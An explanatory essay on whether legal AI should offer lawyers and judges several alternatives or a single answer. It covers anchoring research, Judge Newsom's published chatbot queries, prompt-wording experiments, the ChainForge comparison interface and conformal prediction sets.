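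Adams only partly supports legal AI. Adams's business sells templates that use document automation, in which software assembles text that people wrote in advance. Adams expects generative AI to reproduce the bad drafting it learned from, but would accept a hybrid of the two. Martin also runs a legal technology company, LawDroid. Neither presents a test of whether lawyers choose better when AI offers them alternatives.

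The most developed version of this proposal comes from computer science. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always announces the right decision and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision software to work like Prudence and calls this "evaluative AI". When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. That is weak evidence, since the names give away the expected answer, and Miller concedes that people may like evaluative AI less when they have to use it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, have since tested a version of evaluative AI experimentally.

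### Four forms the alternatives can take

The simplest form is alternative texts, such as several versions of one clause. *Designing Generative AI for Legal Professionals* (Losey, 2024) applies IBM researchers' design principles to legal software and suggests contract tools that can make a clause more aggressive or more cooperative and highlight how the versions differ. Losey would allow a recommendation alongside the alternatives, whereas Miller would generally leave it out. The lawyer can compare the wording quickly but still has to work out what each difference would do in practice.

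Software can also offer alternative legal arguments before drafting any text. Westlaw Brief Builder, a Thomson Reuters product, proposes arguments for a brief and lets the lawyer decide which to pursue, according to *A polished draft is not a legal argument* by Colbert (2026), who heads the company's litigation product. Thomson Reuters' *How AI is learning to work like a senior associate* explains that the tool stops for the lawyer's review at four points before it produces the brief. Martin's three framings are another example of offering alternative arguments. A litigant can often make several arguments at once, so the lawyer is usually making a shortlist, and the main benefit is finding an argument the lawyer would have missed.

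Arguments for each side have a different use, because an advocate cannot choose which side to be on. Thomson Reuters' *Deep Research in CoCounsel Legal prepares you for all sides* gives the example of a dispute about force majeure, a contract term that excuses a party if events beyond its control prevent performance. The tool sets out the user's best arguments and the likely replies, for example that the user gave notice too late. Legal Futures' *Solicitor builds AI adversary designed to dismantle legal arguments* describes a free tool, built by the solicitor Larissa Meredith-Flister, that goes further by asking questions about a lawyer's draft and then attacking it. In her example, the draft relies on a company's 60% market share but never defines the market.

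For a judge, the options are the two sides' positions. Nielsen and colleagues worry about judges using a language model to argue a question back and forth, because they suspect judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases. A judge who is unsure has little to check the output against and may be especially easy to anchor. Schlegel, in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, similarly warns judges against using AI before they have read the record and heard the arguments. Seeing options too early could shape a judge's thinking, as a draft does.

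In the last form, the user answers a series of questions and the software generates the text from the answers, so the user may never see two finished alternatives side by side. The confidentiality agreement that Adams sells has more than 100 questions, though each user answers fewer because earlier answers determine which questions follow. LegalSifter's *Document Assembly or Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this with a competing template that has seven yes-or-no questions, apart from basic details such as the parties and the date. In an older version of Adams's template, when the user changed the agreement from one-way to mutual, the software altered the document in more than 700 places.

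Others want AI to ask questions for different reasons. In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge, wants software to ask the judge to frame the issue before it offers anything. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops with 20 legal experts, who generally preferred chatbots to give the public relevant information and help with their questions, not definitive legal judgments. Some of their reasons, such as the rules against unlicensed legal advice, don't apply to software for lawyers. Software that asks questions can also hide a choice by never asking about it, just as well as a finished draft can.

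### The argument, step by step

The case for options has four steps:

1. A single answer anchors the person who reads it. This is an empirical claim.
2. Alternatives reveal that there is a choice to make. This is partly a matter of logic, but whether lawyers notice the choices that matter is empirical.
3. Choosing requires comparison. This sounds like logic but is empirical, because people can choose without comparing.
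4. Comparison engages the lawyer's judgment. This is true by definition if the lawyer compares the options on their merits, and whether lawyers do so is empirical.

The evidence is strongest for anchoring. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes 2006 work by Englich and colleagues, who found that even experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions towards obviously random numbers. In one experiment, the participants had thrown dice to produce the number themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how AI advice affected pathology experts who had already made their own estimates. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first judgment, whether this made them more accurate or less. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

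A draft or legal theory may anchor people more or less than a figure does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that is closer to drafting, in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions in its output, both in the text and in their own beliefs. This is evidence against starting from one answer, but it doesn't show that starting from three is better. For example, a negotiator who sees caps of £1 million, £2 million and £3 million may never think of asking for £10 million.

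Offering a lawyer several answers reveals only the choices on which those answers differ. Dominguez Braswell points out that a polished answer contains many small decisions the user doesn't see, about chronology, framing and which research to put first. Three polished answers can share all those decisions. Software that makes a lawyer select one answer also can't make the lawyer read the other two, and a lawyer who does read them may just prefer the one that sounds most professional.

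Miller cites a study that complicates the claim about judgment. Rudolph observed trainee anaesthetists in 2003 and found that those who stuck to their first idea did poorly, and those who stayed open to every possibility did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This supports showing the weakness of each option, as both Martin and Miller would, more than it supports offering more options. It also counts somewhat against Martin's ideal of holding several possibilities open before committing to one.

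The argument also needs a fifth step, that people who use their judgment in this way reach better decisions. This claim is empirical too, and only experiments that compare offering people several options with offering them one recommendation can test it.

### A liability cap as one clause and as three

Suppose a manufacturer buys valves for £1 million a year, and its lawyer asks an AI tool for a clause that limits the supplier's liability. (The contract and its figures are invented.) The tool drafts this:

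> In each contract year, the Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the charges payable for that year, except for liability that the law does not allow it to limit.

The clause is short and plausible, so the lawyer deciding whether to accept it will probably check details, such as whether "charges payable" includes tax. Nothing in the wording shows that the clause suits the other side better. If faulty valves force the client to recall its products at a cost of £8 million, it will recover at most £1 million under the clause.

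Now suppose the tool offers three clauses, all with the same exception for liability that the law does not allow the supplier to limit.

| | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | One year's charges (£1m) | £5m a year, the limit of the supplier's insurance | One year's charges (£1m) |
| Further exceptions | None | None | No cap on recall costs |
| Favours | Supplier | Buyer, up to the limit of the insurance | Buyer on recalls, supplier on everything else |
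| Most the client recovers from an £8m recall | £1m | £5m | £8m |
| Most the client recovers from a £2m loss through late delivery | £1m | £2m | £1m |
| Fails when | One bad batch costs more than a year's charges | The insurer refuses to pay, or other claims have used up the cover | The supplier cannot pay, or the large loss is not a recall |

The lawyer must now decide which loss the client should worry about most. Clause C is better than B if the main danger is a large recall, but worse if it is late delivery. The lawyer must also find out whether the supplier could pay more than its insurance covers, and whether the client would pay a higher price for better protection. Seeing only one clause would not have prompted the lawyer to ask these questions. A lawyer who negotiates supply contracts every week would ask them anyway, so options should help most when lawyers work outside their usual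 field.

The tool would ask a sequence of questions, such as which losses could exceed a year's charges, how much insurance the supplier has and whether any kind of loss should have no cap. The answers might lead to a £5 million cap with an exception for recalls. That is better for the client than any clause in the table, though the supplier may refuse it.

The table is also AI output and can be wrong. If the supplier's insurance really stops at £2 million, even a lawyer who compares the clauses carefully will choose on a false premise. A lawyer in a hurry might read only the row showing which party each clause favours. All three clauses also include a cap, so the table doesn't give the client the option of refusing one.

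### How often the lawyer must choose correctly

Some questions do have a right answer, and for these it is possible to calculate when options are worth having. Let *a* be the probability that a single AI answer is right, *k* the probability that the option set contains the right answer, and *p* the probability that the lawyer picks the right answer when it is there. A lawyer who has to choose from the set is right with probability *kp*. To do at least as well as someone who accepts every single answer, the lawyer needs

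*kp* ≥ *a*, so *p* ≥ *a*/*k*

If the single answer is right 85% of the time and three options contain the right one 97% of the time, *p* must be at least 0.85/0.97, or about 88%. Other hypothetical values give these thresholds:

| Single answer right (*a*) | Options contain the right answer (*k*) | Correct choices needed (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 94% |
| 85% | 97% | 88% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% |
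| 99% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The threshold is high because the alternatives are useful in so few cases. Suppose the set always includes the answer the AI would have given on its own. In 85 cases out of 100 that answer is right, and in another 12 the right answer is one of the alternatives. A lawyer who finds it in half of those 12 gains six right answers. Those gains disappear if the lawyer also switches to a wrong alternative in six of the 85 cases, or about 7% of them.

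Allowing the lawyer to write another answer helps only a little. If the lawyer noticed and corrected half of the cases where every option was wrong, the threshold would fall from 88% to 86%.

Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is also a low standard for comparison, because lawyers are supposed to check what they accept. The reviewer from the earlier examples, who catches half of the AI's errors, would raise accuracy from 85% to 89.3%. To match that, a lawyer with three options would have to pick correctly about 92% of the time. This arithmetic doesn't apply to the choice between the three liability clauses, because the right clause depends on what the client wants.

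### Objections and replies

Reviewing several options takes longer than reviewing one answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. A contract with 40 negotiable terms and three versions of each would give the lawyer 120 clauses to read. Adams replies that deciding the terms of a deal is the most valuable part of the work and should take time, but wording them should not. Miller replies more narrowly that the method suits important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. Both replies imply that the software should offer options only on the terms that matter most. But if the software decides which terms those are, the lawyer won't see that choice.

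People may also take whichever option comes first. Shuffling the options could lead to more mistakes. If the AI lists its best answer first, a lawyer who always takes the first option is right 85% of the time, the same as with a single answer. If the software shuffles three options and only one can be right, the same lawyer is right about 32% of the time. Shuffling therefore makes sense for choices like the liability cap, where the AI has no good basis for ranking the options. Where there is a right answer, shuffling harms the inattentive lawyer's client without making the lawyer more attentive.

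The options may also all contain the same mistake. Nielsen and colleagues point out that consistent answers from a language model show at most that it is precise, not that it is accurate. They cite research in which consistent but wrong answers led people to doubt their own correct beliefs. Three clauses that all misstate the same statute could therefore be more convincing than one.

The usual reply is to draw the options from different sources. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several models with different sources and styles of reasoning debate the hypotheses and the evidence. How much this helps depends on how often the models are wrong about the same cases. If three answers were each right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, at least one would be right in 99.7% of cases. The 97% in the example already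 assumes that when the first answer is wrong, the other two are both wrong a fifth of the time. If they were both wrong half the time, the set would contain the right answer in only 92.5% of cases, and the lawyer would have to choose correctly from those sets 92% of the time to match the 85% accuracy of a single answer.

Software that must always produce three options may also pad the list, offering one sensible clause and two poor ones, or the same clause in three styles. Running a query several times doesn't solve this, because the answers then differ by chance. It can expose inconsistencies, as the National Law Review notes, but it adds delay and expense. Martin instead demands fundamentally different framings. A practical test is whether some realistic event would turn out differently for the client under each option. The three liability clauses pass, because a large recall produces a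 different result under each. If the software can't find a second option that passes, it should show only one, with a note that it found no suitable alternative.

Some questions have only one right answer. Offering three filing deadlines, for example, would be worse than giving one with the rule that sets it. In *'Boxing' Choices for Better Dispute Resolution*, Lauritsen (2014) distinguished decisions that rules can settle, such as which financial form to file in a divorce, from those that require people to trade advantages against disadvantages. For the second kind, Lauritsen proposed a "choicebox", a grid of scores for each option on each relevant factor from each person's point of view. In Lauritsen's example, two law partners are choosing between software products. One partner's ratings and priorities put Ace ahead of Apex by 76 points to 69, and the other's put Apex ahead by 86 to 68,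 though neither has made a mistake. The New Zealand Law Society's *Choice still central to lawyers' work* summarises Lauritsen's later argument that nobody can look up or compute the answer to such a choice, because it involves competing values.

Legal AI could offer options for trade-offs and a single sourced answer for rules, but a lawyer may not know which kind of question they have. One clause can raise both a question of law, such as whether a contract may exclude a certain liability, and a trade-off, such as whether the client should agree to the exclusion.

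The objection most likely to grow stronger is that as AI becomes more accurate, departing from its answer is more likely to introduce an error. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave GPT a legal problem from an earlier experiment with judges and found no hallucinations or logical errors in its legal reasoning. By the thresholds above, when a single answer is right 99% of the time, even a lawyer who chooses correctly among options 99 times in 100 does slightly worse than one who accepts the single answer.

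Knowing the law does not tell an AI how much risk a client wants to take, but the AI could ask. After asking about recalls, late deliveries and insurance, it could recommend clause C alone, based on the client's priorities. The lawyer might still want to see clauses A and B, mainly to check that the tool had interpreted those priorities correctly.

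## A judge's questions to chatbots, and an interface that shows many replies

Another way to avoid depending on a single answer is to ask an AI the same question many times and compare the replies. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, tried this by hand in 2024, after asking each question only once in an earlier case. His two opinions are a rare record of how a judge used these tools, because he published his questions and the replies.

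### One question about a trampoline

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden cap. When he was sued over a child's injury, he wanted his insurer to defend him. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word. The trial court consulted dictionaries and decided that the work was not landscaping.

Newsom heard the appeal, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, as a member of the Eleventh Circuit (2024). He was looking for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and the dictionaries did not settle it. If landscaping had to be natural, garden walkways would not count, and if it had to be decorative, regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement would not count either. The trampoline in the photographs did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not say why.

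One of Newsom's clerks asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The reply described altering the visible features of land, for looks or practical use, and included paths and fences. Newsom thought this sensible but worried about accepting it just because it matched his own view. He then asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT's reply began with "Yes". Bard replied that it depended on the definition and that there was "no right or wrong answer". Its reply included a table with a broad definition that covered the trampoline and a narrow one, about vegetation, that did not.

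Newsom took both replies to mean that the work "just might be" landscaping, and mentioned in a footnote that Bard's reply was more equivocal. Bard's reply was close to a set of options, since it gave two readings and the result under each. But Newsom did not have to choose between them, and his summary made the reply sound much like ChatGPT's.

The court decided the case on another ground. In his insurance application, which Alabama law treats as part of the policy, Snell had denied doing any work on recreational or playground equipment. Newsom never had to choose between ChatGPT's "Yes" and his own first impression of the photographs, so the case can't show whether he would have deferred to ChatGPT.

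Newsom's answer to whether chatbots could help judges interpret legal texts was "a pretty firm 'maybe'". He would use them alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation, and never apply their answers mechanically. His reservations included hallucinations, the lack of training data on speech that never reaches the internet, and the risk that lawyers would shop among models for a helpful answer. He also came to think his second question was a mistake, because it asked the model to apply the word to particular facts rather than define it. He suggested that future users try different wordings and several models, or repeat a question and record how often the answer stays the same.

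### Thirty replies about a robbery

Newsom followed some of this advice in *United States v. Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024). Joseph Deleon had robbed a shop by pointing a gun at the cashier, apparently without touching him. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a higher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. Earlier decisions required the court to apply this increase, but Newsom thought they were wrong.

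The judge knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude, Anthropic's model, for its ordinary meaning. When he asked Claude again, the reply was slightly different, which unsettled him because a printed dictionary does not change within seconds.

He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (Bard's successor) the same question ten times each, in a new chat each time. The replies varied in length and in their examples, but Newsom found a "common core" in which physical restraint required tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. He came to see the small differences as a strength, because a survey of ordinary speakers would also produce answers that varied around a shared core. He still doubted that anyone had found the perfect method, and gave chatbots only an auxiliary role.

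The drawback of looking for a common core is that it discards unusual replies. The first of Claude's ten replies listed blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint. In two of the robbery cases Rosenbaum cites from other courts, robbers blocked a victim's path or a bank's doors, and the courts upheld the higher sentence. A judge in one of those cases might have found that first reply the most useful of the thirty.

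### Why the same question gets different replies

A language model writes its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each pick affects the words that follow, so if the first word happens to be "Yes", the rest of the reply will usually justify "Yes". A single reply is therefore one random sample from all the replies the model might have given.

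Suppose a model would answer "Yes" to a question 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time. One reply always hides this split, and three times in ten it gives the less common answer. Two judges who each asked once would get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If someone collects *n* independent replies, the chance that they all agree is

0.7<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.3<sup>*n*</sup>

| Replies collected | Chance that all agree | Chance that most give the less common answer |
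|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% |
| 3 | 37% | 22% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 10 | 3% | 5% |

Ten replies would nearly always reveal the split, though there is also a 10% chance of a tie.

A setting called temperature changes how much the replies vary. It raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At *T* = 1, a 70–30 split between two words stays as it is. At *T* = 0.5 it becomes about 84–16, and as *T* approaches zero the more likely word comes up every time. Newsom's clerk also ran the restraint question at a temperature of zero to get closer to the model's best guess. That is a reasonable aim, but at zero even a 51–49 split would look like complete agreement.

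### Asking the trampoline question again

In their essay on interface design, Nielsen and colleagues criticise the ordinary chat window for showing one final answer from one model and hiding this variation. A user who wants to compare replies has to open a new chat for each one and copy the text somewhere else. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that this effort is why Newsom collected so few replies in *Snell*. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court published its decision. Newsom knew this but did not report any reply from Gemini.

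In March 2025, researchers asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 the judge's trampoline question ten times each. They classified eight of GPT-4's replies as "yes" and two as "leaning yes". They classified all ten of Gemini's as "leaning no", mostly because the replies stated that such a trampoline is "generally not considered" landscaping. Bard's reply had been neutral, but none of these were. The results were the same when the researchers set both models to a temperature of 0.7.

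This is good evidence that the answer depended on which model Newsom asked, and perhaps when. It is weaker evidence for the complaint about single replies, because each model's ten replies all pointed the same way. If ChatGPT behaved in 2024 as GPT-4 did in the rerun, asking it ten times would only have made Newsom more confident in its "Yes". Ten replies are also a small sample. If a fifth of Gemini's replies would have favoured the trampoline, there was still an 11% chance that none of the ten would.

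Nielsen and colleagues kept Newsom's wording in their rerun, so they did not test whether different wording would have changed the result. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested the effect of wording with 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. They asked 15 models whether each loss was covered, and phrased the question in nine ways. One version ended with "yes or no?" and another with "no or yes?". Others asked whether the model agreed that the person was covered, or disagreed that the person was not covered.

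GPT-4 gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only five of the 138 scenarios. In another 63, a single wording changed the verdict. Some of the wordings are confusing for people too, and a judge is unlikely to ask whether a model disagrees with a negative statement. But when Purushothama and colleagues left out the four most troublesome wordings, the models' verdicts were still unanimous in only a third of cases. The researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of drawing replies at random, so chance doesn't explain these differences, and repeating one version of the question would not have revealed them.

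The models in both tests are old. In *Silicon Formalism*, the newer GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for judges given the same problem. Newer models may therefore vary less when the law settles the answer. That experiment did not test questions about the ordinary meaning of a disputed word, which may have no settled answer.

### An interface for comparing replies

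Nielsen and colleagues want courts to use "AI-resilient" interfaces. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) explain in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* that such an interface lets people notice when an AI has made a choice that matters and gives them enough context to judge it. It should also make it easy to recover from a bad choice. The highlighted complaints in the law student experiment are one example, because the full text stays on the page.

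For questions like Newsom's, Nielsen and colleagues propose ChainForge, a free research program that works as follows:

1. The user enters a question, with any alternative wordings, and chooses the models and the number of replies from each.
2. With one click, the program sends every version to every model. Each reply is independent, whereas a chatbot may take earlier messages in the same chat into account.
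3. The program can save the questions and replies in a timestamped file or a spreadsheet, so that other people can inspect them or repeat the test.
4. The user reads the replies side by side. An added feature, which was available only in a research version, finds sentences with similar wording and a similar position in different replies, and highlights them in the same colour.
5. In another view, the program puts similar sentences together and fades the words they share, which makes the differences stand out.

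Nielsen and colleagues used this interface to repeat the *Deleon* experiment, again with ten replies from each of three models. All thirty replies contained a highlighted sentence about limiting or preventing movement, which matched Newsom's common core. Seven also went beyond a definition to draw implications, such as that verbal commands do not count as physical restraint. A further run with 100 replies per model produced the same core.

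The saved file is the clearest improvement. Newsom's appendix already let readers see what he had asked, but a file that anyone can rerun would make it easier to find out that a different model gives the opposite answer. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the replies are accurate.

The comparison tools are harder to assess. At 240 words a minute, the thirty replies, at nearly 2,000 words, would take about eight minutes to read, and the larger run, at about 9,500 words, would take roughly 40. A judge could save time by reading only the highlighted sentences, but would depend on the program to draw attention to anything unusual, and could make an error of omission if it didn't. The highlighting also follows wording and position, so it could give the same colour to "this is landscaping" and "this is not landscaping". The view that fades repeated words would help, because the "not" should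 stand out.

### When the replies agree and are wrong

Newsom thought the ideal test of ordinary meaning would be to ask every living speaker of American English. Purushothama and colleagues had a small version of this test, an earlier survey that had collected about 30 answers to each of the same insurance scenarios. Even with the wording that worked best and a cut-off fitted to the survey, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority view in only 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always guessing that the loss was covered.

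In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The artist's insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought it covered the paint damage, but GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 85 percentage points higher than "not covered". Thirty replies drawn from those probabilities would nearly all have been "covered", so a judge looking for their common core would have found a reading that few people shared.

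Nielsen and colleagues also warn of the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a false statement more readily after seeing it repeatedly. An interface that shows the same mistake thirty times could therefore make a judge more confident in that mistake than a chat window would.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that Newsom's trampoline question assumes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics have challenged only the second assumption. If the first is wrong, a 70–30 split in the replies might reflect real disagreement among English speakers or the wording of the question. The judge cannot tell which from the replies alone, but still has to decide the case.

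### Do judges ask AI about the hardest cases?

Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will use AI mostly in hard cases. They base this on a theory that George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed in 1984, which holds that people tend to settle disputes with an obvious outcome, so the cases that courts decide are unusually close. Similarly, a judge has little reason to ask a chatbot about a word whose meaning is obvious.

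If they are right, a model's average accuracy would overstate how well it serves judges. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and nine questions in ten are easy. Its average accuracy is 91.5%. If four out of five questions that judges actually ask it are hard, it will be right only 67% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

The evidence for the hypothesis comes mainly from outside the courts. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people planning trips turned to AI more when they were uncertain, and research showing that child protection workers relied more on an algorithm when unsure about a situation. Newsom's behaviour in *Snell* fits the hypothesis, but he may have picked difficult cases to demonstrate the method. Nielsen and colleagues also cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome first and then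 had an AI write the justification, so being stuck was not their reason for using it.

It is also uncertain whether AI is less reliable in hard cases. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge research in which a model's confidence did not predict whether its answers about the law were correct. If that is still true, a model could give thirty matching replies to a hard question and divided replies to an easy one, and the interface would be a poor guide to which answers need more checking.

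### How to test the interface on judges

Nielsen and colleagues rerun one judge's questions but report no trial in which judges used the interface. Swoopes and colleagues interviewed 22 legal professionals, who averaged 16.5 years in law, about three related tools. One of them, CorpusStudio, shows a writer up to 50 similar sentences from earlier documents, partly to keep the writer from anchoring on one example. Interviews can show whether lawyers would want such a tool, but not whether it would improve their decisions.

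The insurance scenarios could provide a fairer test. Some judges would see one AI reply, others thirty, and others none, and all would predict how most people understood each policy. Researchers could then compare the predictions with the survey. Scenarios like the paint-filled bathtub would be especially informative because they would show whether thirty matching but wrong replies mislead judges more than one wrong reply does.

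## Experiments that compared several options with one recommendation

Computer scientists have run several large experiments comparing single AI answers with lists of alternatives, though on simpler tasks than a judge's or lawyer's. Most participants were online workers, and nearly all the questions had one right answer, so the researchers could count mistakes. Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used much weaker models than lawyers use now. The error rates are out of date, but people may still treat a list of options in much the same way.

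### Arguments for one answer or for two

The task closest to legal reasoning comes from the Law School Admission Test, the American entrance exam for law schools. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave online workers 20 of the test's logic questions, which have four possible answers each and need no legal knowledge. An AI model recommended one answer and showed its confidence. The model was right on 65% of the questions, about the same as people working alone in a pilot study (67%).

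Each condition had about 100 people. One group had no AI, and another saw only the recommendation and the confidence figure. Other groups also saw either a short argument for the recommended answer or arguments for the AI's top two answers. The researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote those for wrong answers in the same style, so a wrong answer could come with a plausible argument.

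Every group with AI did better than the unaided group and the AI alone. People who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence got about 20% more questions right than unaided people. Adding an argument made no significant difference, and neither did arguing for two answers instead of one (p = 0.68). When the AI was wrong, people who saw an argument for its answer did worse than those who saw only the recommendation and confidence. Across the study's tasks, arguing for two answers tended to reduce this harm, but it also helped less when the AI was right. Bansal and colleagues compared accuracy but not speed.

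This is a weak test of option sets because the AI still recommended one of its two answers. The question also listed all four possible answers, so the person had already seen the one that the second argument supported. In the liability cap example, the extra clauses are useful mainly because the lawyer may not have thought of them.

Bansal and colleagues also tested software that showed evidence for an alternative only when the AI's confidence was low. In two further tasks, people judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. For the 25 reviews on which the AI was least confident, the software highlighted evidence for both verdicts. Those 25 included seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often on these reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. One likely reason is that the AI was right about the other 18, so wrongly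 doubting it on those could cancel out the benefit of catching its mistakes.

People were more likely to find the AI's help useful when it gave them more to read. On the law school questions, 66% of those who saw two arguments called it useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only a recommendation and the AI's confidence in it. Lawyers' enthusiasm for a tool that offers options would therefore be poor evidence that it improves their decisions.

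### How to build a prediction set

Medical software often shows several possible diagnoses without giving arguments for any of them. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a review of experiments, includes a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which doctors judging skin lesions received one of three kinds of help: a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was cancerous, or pictures of similar lesions. The single probability addresses the most urgent question but suggests no alternative diagnosis, and with the pictures, the doctor has to work out the diagnosis by comparison. A probability for each diagnosis is the closest to a set of options, because the doctor can see when two diagnoses are nearly tied.

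These probabilities can mislead because, as Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, a modern neural network's confidence scores often don't match how often it is right. A prediction set is a list of candidate answers built to contain the right one with a stated frequency, without relying directly on those scores. The usual method for building one is conformal prediction.

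Suppose a law firm's software sorts contract clauses into five types, and the firm wants the correct type to be on the list 90% of the time. (The figures are invented.) The method has three steps:

1. Score the candidates. The model gives each type a probability, and the software subtracts it from 1 to get a misfit score. A high score means that the type fits the clause badly.
2. Set a threshold using past cases. The firm takes 99 old clauses whose correct types its lawyers have already established. The software calculates the misfit score of the correct type for each clause, sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Suppose that score is 0.80.
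3. List every candidate that passes, which here means every type with a misfit score of 0.80 or less.

For one new clause, the result might be:

| Clause type | Model's probability | Misfit score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Liability cap | 0.31 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Warranty | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Termination | 0.06 | 0.94 | No |
| Force majeure | 0.03 | 0.97 | No |

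The lawyer sees two candidates, indemnity and liability cap. If the model had given termination a probability of 0.93, the list would have contained only termination. If the five probabilities had been 0.26, 0.24, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.13, it would have contained three candidates. A longer list therefore means the model is less certain.

With *n* past cases and a permitted error rate of *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the new clause comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, the misfit score of its correct type is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the software sorts all the scores. It takes one of the lowest 90 places 90% of the time, and in those cases the correct type is on the list. This is true even if the model's probabilities are poor, though the lists will then be longer.

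The 90% is an average over all clauses. If a fifth of the clauses are hard, the list could contain the correct type for 96% of the easy ones and only 66% of the hard ones. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for cases with long lists, where a lawyer is likely to need it most. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that the theory does not settle how a person should use the list. Two candidates on it may be equally likely, or one may be much more likely than the other.

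### Fixed lists and lists that vary in length

Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets on 450 online workers, 50 for each combination of task and type of help. The workers named objects in photographs that appeared for about a fifth of a second, chose the emotion expressed in an online comment, or classified a name in a sentence, for example as a company or a politician. Some workers had no help. Others saw either the model's three most likely answers or a prediction set, along with how often such lists contained the right answer. The researchers designed both kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

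| Task | Model's first answer right | Right answer among top three | Right answer in prediction set | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People given prediction sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people given fixed lists of three. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Prediction sets clearly beat no help on all three tasks, and fixed lists did so on two. People classified names fastest with prediction sets but judged emotions fastest with no help.

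No group saw only the model's first answer, so the experiment can't show that a set is better than one recommendation. On two of the tasks, the results suggest the opposite, because the model's first answer was right more often than people with any kind of help. On the emotion task, someone who always accepted that answer would have scored 67.2%, eight points more than people with prediction sets. On the object task, even unaided people did better than the model.

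Prediction sets also had their greatest advantage over lists of three when they contained just one answer. Much of that advantage may therefore have come from leaving out poor alternatives when the model's confidence was high. But a single answer is more informative in this design than in an ordinary chatbot, because users know that the software lists more answers when its confidence is lower.

When Cresswell and colleagues made the emotion lists longer, from 2.49 answers to 2.77 on average, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The object-recognition model was poor at recognising a few kinds of object, such as bandages and batteries, and people given its prediction sets tended to do worse on these than people with no help.

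### Easy images and unfamiliar ones

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included a group that saw one answer. The researchers asked 600 online workers to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Four of the images were like those used to set the threshold. The researchers distorted the other 12 with effects such as blur, snow and frost to make them unlike the images the model was trained on.

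A quarter of the workers had no AI. The rest saw the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a prediction set, and all of them could search for other labels. Overall, people labelled 41% of the images correctly with no AI, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with a prediction set. Those who saw ten answers or a prediction set took slightly longer.

Although these averages are similar, the results differed greatly between kinds of image. In the table below, the figure in brackets is how often the display included the right answer.

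| Images | Average size of set | One answer | Ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, with smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Distorted, easy | 17 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
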